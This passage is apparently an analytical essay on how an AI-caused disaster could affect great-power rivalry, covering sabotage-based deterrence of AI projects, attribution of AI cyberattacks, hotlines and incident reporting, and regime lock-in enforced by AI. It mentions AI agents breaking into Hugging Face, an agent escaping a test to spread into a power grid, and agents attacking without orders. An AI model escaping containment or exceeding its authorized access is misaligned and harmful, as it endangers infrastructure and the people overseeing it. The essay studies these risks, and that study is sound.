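| Preemption | Both race, because each fears the rival's victory more than catastrophe |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other state races to catch up |

A disaster that frightened both states could move them from Preemption toward Trust or Safe Harmony. But the grid attack strikes only one country. If that country leads in AI and its rival is unharmed, Subversion is more likely, and voters who wanted a pause may soon regret it. A worldwide disaster, or one whose causes both governments understood, would be a better basis for mutual restraint.

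### Sputnik and the missile gap

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, but it greatly alarmed Americans because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead across the world. They knew which rival to fear, the technology was clearly useful as a weapon, and the accepted defense against Soviet missiles was to have American ones.

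Within a year the United States had responded by creating the space agency NASA and a new military research agency, and by passing a law to fund science education. Politicians also warned of a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles. President Eisenhower doubted it existed, partly because of photographs from secret spy flights that he did not want to reveal. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap and won the 1960 presidential election.

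By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead. But the build-up continued, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. About 400 Minuteman missiles are still in service. The false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead helped start a program that continued after the belief was disproved, much like the domestic ratchet effect.

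Sputnik caused less of the missile buildup than it seems, because Eisenhower had already made long-range missiles a top national priority in 1955 and many of them would have been built without the satellite. Sputnik is also evidence about only one of the two fears, the fear of falling behind a rival, because hardly anyone concluded from it that rockets were too dangerous to build.

An accident three years earlier better shows how countries respond to fear of the technology itself. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test was more than twice as powerful as predicted. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. Public alarm over fallout contributed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but only nine years later, in 1963. The treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It covered only tests the parties could check and left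 out underground ones, which, as The New Indian Express points out, other countries could not detect from a distance. The United States and the Soviet Union kept developing weapons through underground tests.

### China in the American debate of 2026

The United States went through a milder version of this conflict in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident caused little damage, and nobody blamed a foreign country. Competition with China nevertheless became the main argument against slowing down AI development.

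On September 10 a reporter asked President Trump whether he was concerned that AI could lead to human extinction. He said he was not, and that his concern was what would happen "if we don't win AI", according to Sanger and Volz in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. The same day Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said he would rather have American killer robots than Chinese ones. He put the American lead at about six months, according to El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA*, and argued that if the government shut down the industry, China would catch up in that time, pull far ahead and leave Americans without the tools to defend themselves.

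Two days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that more capable agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then having democratic countries agree on limits, and finally seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported him, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* in The Straits Times.

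Trump answered on September 14 by calling the danger a "hoax" and writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, had ruled out a moratorium the day before, saying China would overtake the United States. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Republican Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Democrat Gary Peters also worried about falling behind.

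Cruz and Amodei disagree less about China than it seems. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, and he wants tighter limits on its access to advanced chips. But he hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work, longer than the six-month lead Cruz described, so the plan depends on widening the lead, slowing China as well, or both.

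In the Armstrong model, the chip limits have an uncertain effect on safety. They would increase the lead, Δ, which would allow the leader to be more careful, but they might also increase enmity. If the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity grew from 0.4 to 0.6, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.5. The New Indian Express notes that in the model of the four situations, Subversion ends when the country that is behind comes to see catastrophe as more harmful, not when it has fewer chips.

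China's first reactions suggest that the concern about enmity is justified. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the call for a slowdown as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. This is an example of the security dilemma, because Amodei meant the proposal to make everyone safer and the newspaper treated it as a move against China.

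Others questioned the assumption that China would race ahead. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked at the hearing why a government that severely restricts the internet would let rogue AI agents operate freely, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. China's spy chief had warned that month that AI could endanger the Communist Party's control. But a government can tightly control AI at home and still want the best military AI.

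Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a pause on the most advanced American models together with a verifiable treaty. In MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, he argues that Chinese companies train their models on American ones, so an American pause would slow China too. If so, each month of pause would shrink the American lead by less than a month, and Cruz's six months would last longer than he thinks.

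Bipartisan Senate talks on an AI safety bill had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The episode is evidence that politicians can turn a safety alarm into an argument for racing even when no rival was involved in the incident. It is much weaker evidence that the alarm sped up the race, because American officials had been calling AI a race for years, and in 2024 a congressional commission on China had recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The alarm also moved some people toward slowing down, since the heads of the leading laboratories jointly supported a slowdown for the first time after it.

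### Three ways to lose a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) carries three dangers. A country could lose the race, the race could provoke a war, or the winner could lose control of its AI. Arms races have always involved the first two dangers. The third weakens the case for racing because it would harm the winner too.

They doubt that China is racing at all. China shows little public sign of trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American actors have constructed and promoted nearly all of the story of a race. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. But the story can become true if China believes that the United States is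 racing and responds. The missile gap is a precedent for a build-up based on a mistaken belief about a rival.

They think states are unlikely for now to launch a preventive attack on a rival's AI program, partly because leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction and partly because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. A disaster could remove the first reason. Leaders who had seen AI shut down a national grid would take loss of control more seriously, but also the possibility that a rival's AI could overpower them.

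Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share AI safety research even if they cannot agree on anything else. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. For the same reason, the United States gave the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. After an AI accident, the country responsible could publish what went wrong. In the model's terms, this could raise safety without slowing either side.

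### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states will deter one another from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that seeks such a monopoly endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it. Its rivals will therefore disable the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects this has little reason to try.

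The possible attacks escalate in stages. Spies first learn about the project, then hackers or insiders secretly sabotage the model's training. The next stages are open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, physical attacks on the same targets, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They argue that this kind of deterrence already exists by default, because data centers are hard to defend and burying them would take years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

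If they are right, deterrence could restrain a post-disaster race. A frightened government that started a crash program would know that its rivals could stop it. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that cyberattacks would work, and such doubt would weaken the deterrent.

A more serious problem is that a government could mistake an accident for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that rivals could misread each other, and they want each side to know in advance what the other is prepared to do. But they also recommend covert attacks and point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide them, which also makes an innocent failure look suspicious.

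If one large training run in ten fails for ordinary reasons and a rival secretly sabotages another one in a hundred, the chance that a particular failure is sabotage is about 9 percent. If sabotage became an accepted policy and the rival ruined one run in twenty, the chance would rise to about a third. Accidents would be no more common, but a government would have far more reason to retaliate after one.

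The confusion would be worse in the grid disaster. Under MAIM, an attack on power plants near a large data center is a recognized way to stop a rival's AI project. If some of the disabled plants supplied such a data center, officials might well conclude that a foreign government was responsible, even if the attackers were five people with a downloaded model. Officials would also have to decide quickly, because a rival that had just disabled their most advanced AI project might be about to finish its own.

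Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states build their largest data centers far from cities and that inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. Distance from cities would have helped here, because an attack on a remote data center's own power supply would not look like an attack on a national grid. States would have to choose remote sites before the disaster, since moving a data center takes years.

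## Loss of trust between states

What officials already think of their rivals partly determines whether they see a failed data center as an accident or an attack. E-IR's *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* quotes the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who defines trust between states as the belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation". Mistrust is the belief that the other side would rather exploit that cooperation. A state can therefore trust a rival it dislikes, as long as it thinks the rival would rather keep an agreement than cheat on it.

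### How one incident can end cooperation

Suppose two rivals have agreed to keep AI agents out of each other's infrastructure and to let inspectors visit their largest data centers. The first state is 80 percent sure that the second is honest, meaning that it will keep the agreement if the other side does. Then AI agents running on servers in the second state damage the first state's power grid. This could happen to an honest state through an accident or a crime, but it is more likely if the state is cheating. Say the chance is 10 percent with an honest rival and 30 percent with a dishonest one. The first state's belief that its rival is honest should fall to:

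(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 57%

Whether that is enough depends on the payoffs. Suppose each state gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if it defects (breaks the agreement) while the other cooperates, 1 if both defect, and −1 if it cooperates while the other defects. An honest rival cooperates and a dishonest one defects. If p is the probability that the rival is honest, the expected payoff is 3p − (1 − p) for cooperating and 2p + (1 − p) for defecting. Cooperating is at least as good only if p is at least two-thirds. The first state's estimate of p was well above this threshold before the incident and is now below it, so the state abandons the agreement even though its rival is still probably honest.

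One clean inspection could repair this loss of trust. Suppose inspectors would find nothing wrong 80 percent of the time in an honest state and 40 percent of the time in a dishonest one, which might hide the evidence. A clean result would raise trust to 73 percent, and a bad one would cut it to 31 percent. But the inspections are part of the agreement, so if the first state withdraws, or the second expels the inspectors in retaliation, neither side gets the evidence that might have changed its mind. Two honest states could then distrust each other for decades because of one accident.

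Trust between states may eventually recover. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models two groups that sometimes mistake a friendly act for a hostile one. A mistake can start a long spiral of retaliation. But after enough time, continued hostility is hardly evidence of bad intentions, because a well-meaning group would be retaliating too, and one group risks cooperating again. States can also speed up the process by taking risks to show that they are trustworthy. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other this way if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take such risks. In December 1988, for example, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return, which a leader planning to expand would have been unlikely to do.

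### Why AI incidents are hard to attribute

The drop in trust depends on how much more likely the incident is with a dishonest rival than with an honest one. If it were only twice as likely, trust would fall to 67 percent and the agreement would barely survive. If it were equally likely either way, trust would not change. A good investigation can therefore save an agreement, but AI incidents are hard to investigate. Four very different versions of the grid disaster could look the same on the first day.

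| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | An AI agent escaped from a test and spread to the grid's control systems | The developer's records of the test |
| Misuse | Five people used a model they had downloaded | Seized computers, payments for servers |
| Sabotage | A rival tampered with an AI system that the grid's own engineers used | Altered code or training data |
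| State attack | A foreign military ordered its AI agents to cut the power | Intercepted orders, earlier spying on the grid |

After a cyberattack by an AI agent, investigators have to find out who built the model, who ran it and what instructions it received. A model built in one country can run on rented servers in a second for a customer in a third. After an ordinary cyberattack, analysts look for habits such as reused code and regular working hours, but an AI agent can write new code for every attack and work around the clock. The best evidence of intent is the agent's record of instructions, which may be on a foreign company's computers or no longer exist. An agent can also attack without being told to. Even complete records would then contain no order to attack, and a suspicious government might conclude that someone had deleted the order.

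Attackers can plant false evidence as well. During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, malicious software disabled the organizers' computer systems. Parts of the software resembled the work of North Korean hackers, but researchers found that the attackers had forged some of the clues. In 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

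Other countries may doubt even a correct finding. Governments often keep their best evidence secret to protect their spies, so everyone else has to decide whether to believe them without seeing it.

A state can also come under suspicion before there is evidence against it. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, and named China as probably the best equipped to carry one out, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Later that month a cyberattack disrupted Britain's welfare ministry. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the government was treating it as AI-enabled, but investigators had not established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A warning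 about who could carry out an attack is useful for planning defenses, but it is weak evidence of who was behind a later attack, especially if criminals can use similar tools.

### RAND's crisis exercises

The research organization RAND has tested how American decision-makers might respond when they cannot tell who is responsible for a cyberattack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in the spring of 2025, in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first round, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening worldwide, and nobody knew who was behind them. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI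 agents were responsible and still spreading.

Players in all four exercises debated who the culprit was, and in particular whether China was involved, because the most effective responses to different culprits were incompatible. They considered a Chinese attack an act of war and wanted to preempt further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. But a terrorist attack might need a broad coalition that included China, and a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks.

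The players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening critical infrastructure and military communications against attack, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. But they leaned toward more aggressive responses because they didn't know whether more attacks would follow. In this scenario, a move against China in the first round would have alienated the partner they needed in the second. Players also asked for faster ways to trace an AI agent's owner and to tell an accident from an attack, and for a back channel to China set up before a crisis.

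These results are suggestive at best. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercises cannot show how Beijing would have interpreted American moves. RAND's later series of ten exercises, in which a laboratory accident releases an AI-generated virus, had 119 participants. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. In that scenario, states also raced to obtain similar weapons, which added to the danger from the accident.

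### Three breakdowns of trust

In June 1946, less than a year after atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control and inspect all dangerous nuclear activity, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first and work out controls later. Each side was asking the other to risk being exploited first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition kept it from taking effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

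The United States and the Soviet Union had little trust to lose by then. Their wartime alliance was already breaking down, and Stalin had begun building a bomb before Baruch spoke. The two countries did lose a chance to set up inspections that might have produced trust later. They did not begin inspecting each other's missile sites until 1988, under a treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. This 42-year gap resembles the trap in the numerical example, though the plan's failure probably resulted from mistrust more than it caused it.

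The United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 within two weeks, even though President Kennedy no longer had any reason to trust Soviet assurances about weapons in Cuba. Soviet officials had told him they would not place offensive weapons there, and then American spy planes photographed nuclear missile sites on the island. Under the settlement, the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Cuba refused to admit inspectors, so the Americans checked the withdrawal by photographing the missiles on the decks of departing ships.

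Kennedy also faced a problem of attribution at the most dangerous point of the Cuban missile crisis. On October 27, 1962, a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba. Kennedy's advisers had earlier favored retaliating for such an attack, but he chose to wait. Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's approval, so a quick reprisal would have punished the Soviet leadership for something it had not ordered.

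Communication between the United States and the Soviet Union improved within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, one message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had taken nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in readable form. In August 1963 the two countries opened a direct teletype link, the first hotline, and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. But the Soviet Union increased its long-range missiles from a few dozen in 1962 to more than 1,000 by 1970. The crisis was only one cause of this build-up, since the United States was well ahead and was adding missiles of its own. The two countries did not agree to limit such missiles until 1972.

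The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 is closer to what might follow an AI accident, because nobody has established what happened. The first known cases appeared in Wuhan, where a laboratory studied bat coronaviruses. The virus may have passed to people from animals or escaped in a laboratory accident. In March 2020 a Chinese official suggested that the US Army had brought it to Wuhan. The next month President Trump said he had seen evidence that it came from the laboratory.

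A joint team from China and the World Health Organization (WHO) investigated the outbreak in Wuhan in early 2021, a year after it began. The team called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", but the head of the WHO said the team had struggled to get raw data and that all hypotheses remained open. China rejected a second phase that would have included laboratory audits. In June 2025 a WHO expert group concluded that the available evidence favored an animal origin, but said it could not rule out a laboratory accident without information China had not provided.

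Scientific cooperation suffered too. The United States stopped funding research at the Wuhan laboratory, and in 2023 it barred the laboratory from federal money for ten years. A 1979 science and technology agreement between the United States and China lapsed in August 2024. They renewed it that December, but only for basic research, excluding the most sensitive technologies. The pandemic only partly explains this decline. A trade war and an American campaign against Chinese economic espionage had begun in 2018, and by early 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had cut its staff in China from about 47 to 14. The dispute made it harder to restore contacts that might have helped settle it.

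### When shared danger brings rivals together

After a disaster, rivals may cooperate because both fear the next one. In the numerical example, shared danger can make cooperation possible without increasing trust, because it can reduce how much trust cooperation requires. The table shows what happens when both sides come to see a breakdown as more dangerous.

| After the incident | Value if both defect | Value of being exploited | Trust needed |
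|---|---|---|---|
| No change in the stakes | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Mutual defection looks worse | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Being exploited looks worse too | 0 | −2 | 67% |

If only mutual defection looks worse, the two states can keep cooperating at 57 percent trust. But a disaster that shows how dangerous AI is may also make holding back alone seem more dangerous. In this example the two effects cancel out, and the agreement collapses as before.

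The Cuban crisis mostly had the first effect. Both leaders had come close to a war that would have ruined both countries, and each knew that the other had too. The pandemic was also a shared danger and killed millions of people, but each government could close its borders and develop vaccines without the other's help, and both had political reasons to blame the other. This suggests that a shared danger brings rivals together only when they need each other to overcome it.

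A rogue AI that copied itself across the world's networks would probably meet this condition, since no country could remove it alone. The grid disaster probably would not, because it hits one country, whose rivals might even gain from it.

### Hotlines and incident notification

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, the United States and China agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, which also set up a regular dialogue on AI. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that, before the agreement, officials had discussed warning each other about rogue AI anywhere in the world and about any action by an autonomous system that the other side might mistake for an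 attack.

Both kinds of warning have good precedents. On the day the spy plane was shot down over Cuba, another American plane strayed over Siberia, and Khrushchev complained that Moscow could have taken it for a nuclear bomber. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. They made this promise during the Cold War, so it did not depend on much trust.

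Promptly reporting an accident can also be evidence of honesty. Suppose an honest state would promptly report its own AI accident 80 percent of the time, and a dishonest one 40 percent. A prompt report after the incident in the example would raise trust from 57 to 73 percent, as the clean inspection did, while silence would lower it to 31 percent. A notification agreement therefore makes silence look worse, even when a government is silent only because it does not yet know what happened.

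A crisis channel between governments works only if both sides answer it. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. As of mid-November 2026, public statements about the new AI channel still did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. Trump and Xi met again in November and agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement included this promise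 (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

A government also cannot warn a rival about an accident that its own companies have concealed from it. China has made some preparations for AI accidents. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Two months later, Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Guidelines issued that September divide AI incidents into four levels of severity and cover prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues think Chinese rules still mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped. They recommend requiring developers to test for catastrophic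 risks and to commit in advance to safety measures.

Zhang and colleagues describe a California law that gives developers 24 hours to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A voluntary European code allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Either deadline could be too slow for a hotline if officials are considering retaliation on the first night.

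### Joint investigation

A joint investigation by both sides could produce a finding that neither government would produce alone. But the WHO mission to Wuhan shows how little such an investigation can settle when the host country controls the evidence. An international investigation can also lose its mandate. In 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created a body to determine who was using chemical weapons in Syria. After the body blamed the Syrian government, Syria's ally Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017.

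An investigation of an AI incident would have to begin quickly, because companies routinely delete records. Investigators would also need access to the model and its instructions, which a developer would want to keep from a foreign rival. States could agree before any incident on which records companies must preserve, which experts may examine them, and how to test a model without copying it. They could also let investigators publish their technical findings without naming a culprit. This would leave open the political question of blame, but it might establish that an incident was an accident before anyone retaliated.

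### Britain's plan for a global agreement

Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to reach a global agreement on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) names permanent human control over AI systems as the central principle. Burnham hopes leaders will adopt a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on November 27 and 28, 2027. IBTimes UK lists four proposed safeguards: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit.

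The United States may well oppose binding rules. In September 2026 all G20 members endorsed American-led principles that favor existing regulators and focus on demonstrated harms, as TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports. Trump has since said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, argued on December 5 that the West and China need not agree on everything but can agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, testing and human control (*UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril*, 2026). Incident reporting is probably the easiest place to start, because Washington and Beijing have already accepted the idea. If Britain extended their channel to other countries, a government whose power grid had just failed could at least ask several others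 what they knew before deciding whom to blame.

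## What could make the changes permanent

An emergency law, an arms race or a broken treaty can do great harm and still end within a generation. Nobody can observe that a change is permanent, but we can ask how likely it is to end in any given year. If that yearly chance, *h*, stays constant, the change has a half-life, the time after which it is as likely as not to have ended:

half-life ≈ 0.69 / h

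| Yearly chance of reversal | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 5 years | 1 in a million | Almost none |
| 2% | 35 years | 13% | 1 in 600 million |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 99% | 90% |

A regime with a 2 percent chance of ending each year might outlive its founder. With a 0.01 percent chance, it might last longer than recorded history so far. Even that is short compared with the billion years in Schwitzgebel's washout argument. A half-life of a billion years would require a yearly chance below one in a billion.

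Small doubts about a regime's yearly chance of ending matter a lot over long periods. Suppose we are 99 percent sure that a new regime's yearly chance of ending is 2 percent, but allow a 1 percent chance that it is 0.01 percent. The regime's overall chance of lasting a thousand years is then about 0.9 percent, almost all of which comes from the possibility that the lower rate is correct. If the regime is still in power after 200 years, the probability that the lower rate is correct has risen to 36 percent.

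### How long autocracies have lasted

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, tracked 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. In a typical year, about 2 percent of the monarchies and 13 percent of the military regimes collapsed. The average regime lasted about 14 years, twice as long as the average leader. The 2 percent rate is for monarchies, the most durable kind of modern autocracy, and most autocracies have been much easier to reverse.

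These figures overstate how quickly the harm ends, because more than half of the collapses led to another autocracy. When Iran's monarchy fell in 1979, for example, clerics set up a new autocracy. The count also depends on what qualifies as a new regime. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, treat the 1941 invasion of Iran and the 1953 coup as the ends of separate regimes. For the years that both datasets cover, they count 925 regimes, including democracies, while Geddes and colleagues count 487.

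The rate of regime breakdown has also varied widely over time and between countries. Djuve and colleagues found that 1 to 5 percent of the world's regimes broke down each year from 1880 to the First World War, compared with about 20 percent in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?*, Oman's sultanate has survived for centuries, while Bolivia's regimes have lasted four and a half years on average.

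### Path dependence and critical junctures

A process is path-dependent if early events strongly affect which outcomes are likely much later. A simple model is a bag that holds one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends heavily on the first few draws. If the first ball is red, the expected final share of red rises from 50 to 67 percent. Once the bag holds 50 balls of each color, drawing a red one raises the expected final share only to 50.5 percent.

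Political scientists use the term critical juncture for a short period when people have unusually wide choices and their decisions have lasting effects. A disaster can create one. In the first month after an attack on the power grid, for example, parliament could put a new monitoring agency under the courts as easily as under the prime minister. If it starts under the prime minister, then ten years later it has its own staff, contractors and allies, and moving it under the courts would mean defeating all of them, as in the ratchet effect. However, critical junctures are much easier to identify afterwards, and historians who look for them may overlook the crises that changed nothing.

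Countries that return to democracy often have trouble with what the previous government left behind. V-Dem, a Swedish institute that measures democracy worldwide, found that 46 percent of the declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023 were reversed after democracy had broken down, on average within five years of the start of the decline. But *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) found that nearly 90 percent of the countries that returned to democracy after 1994 failed to sustain it at that level for five years. Only Mali and Malawi sustained it that long, and both had become undemocratic again by the sixth year.

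Bianchi and colleagues blame relapses partly on repressive laws and loyal appointees that outlast the government responsible for them. Poland's Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, but the constitutional court it had filled with its supporters kept obstructing the new government's reforms. Relapse is still different from lock-in, because countries that move back and forth recover often, and lock-in requires recovery to be rare. The recent record also may not be typical, since about 80 percent of the recoveries before 1994 lasted.

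### What has ended bad regimes

Bad regimes have ended because rulers died, soldiers and officials defected, the economy failed, foreign rivals intervened, or people stopped believing in the regime. If each cause added 0.4 percentage points to the annual rate at which such regimes end, the total rate would be 2 percent. Eliminating four of the causes would leave a half-life of about 170 years. For a half-life of 6,900 years, advanced AI would have to cut the total rate by 99.5 percent, which would require weakening all five.

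Death is the most certain limit on a ruler's power, but regimes usually survive their ruler's death. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) looked at autocrats who had ruled for at least 20 years and were in power after the Cold War. Of these, 31 percent died in office, 24 percent fell to protests and 10 percent to coups. An earlier study by the same researchers covered all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87 percent of cases the regime stayed intact through the following year, compared with 43 percent after other kinds of exit, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*.

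A successor with different values can still slowly change a regime after its ruler dies. Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes ended because later leaders softened them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind or trained an AI to imitate him closely. Copies of him could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and no successor would have softened the regime. Since most regimes already survive a ruler's death, longer lives for rulers would probably do more to prevent this softening than to prevent sudden collapse.

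Defection is probably the most important of the five. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that protests usually bring down a ruler when security forces refuse to protect him or step in to remove him. A coup also needs soldiers willing to take part. An army of obedient machines would not refuse orders to fire on a crowd. More generally, automating the work of the state could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

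Loyal machines would also make the other causes less dangerous to the regime. Djuve and colleagues found that regimes were more likely to break down in poor countries and in those with slow or negative growth, and that poverty was strongly linked to popular uprisings. But an uprising threatens a government much less if its forces cannot defect. The five causes are therefore not really independent, and a government might need to eliminate fewer of them than we would expect from simply adding them up.

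AI could also directly reduce the risk of economic failure. A government that owned automated factories would depend less on willing workers and taxpayers, and better forecasts could help it avoid mistakes. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think long-serving rulers make mistakes partly because they surround themselves with "yes men". An AI adviser would have no career to lose by giving bad news, though a ruler might prefer one trained to flatter.

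Foreign rivals would matter less if one state used AI to gain a decisive military lead, or if AI made defense so much easier than attack that no state could intervene in another. MacAskill thinks defense could have this advantage in space. If nobody can conquer a defended star system, the first groups to settle the stars might keep them indefinitely.

Shifts in belief could stop changing society if people design the minds of the next generation. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences someone has chosen. A dictator could populate a country with beings who sincerely support the regime, and so would not need to watch them. Even a free society could stop its moral progress this way, if that progress depends on young people disagreeing with their elders.

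### Rules enforced by AI

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case for AI-supported lock-in, and MacAskill summarizes it. Suppose the world's one dominant power wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It gives the AGI control over the police and the military, or builds police and military AI systems that obey the constitution and consult the AGI about unclear cases. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, the power reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same goals.

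The last step is the main difference from human institutions, in which each generation of judges and officers interprets the rules a little differently. Two countries could use the method to enforce a treaty without a world government, if each could verify what the other's AI systems had been built to do.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. Under this definition, society can keep changing after lock-in. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might change many times, but the long-run possibilities could still be much narrower than before.

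In MacAskill and Assadi's dictator example, each secure period lets the government gain another one twice as long. MacAskill calls this process "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the government's risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 30 percent in every stage, only about one such government in 35 would survive ten stages, or roughly 10,000 years. But if the risk is 30 percent in the first stage and halves each time, about half would never fall. Lock-in is therefore possible even if the government's hold on power is weak at first.

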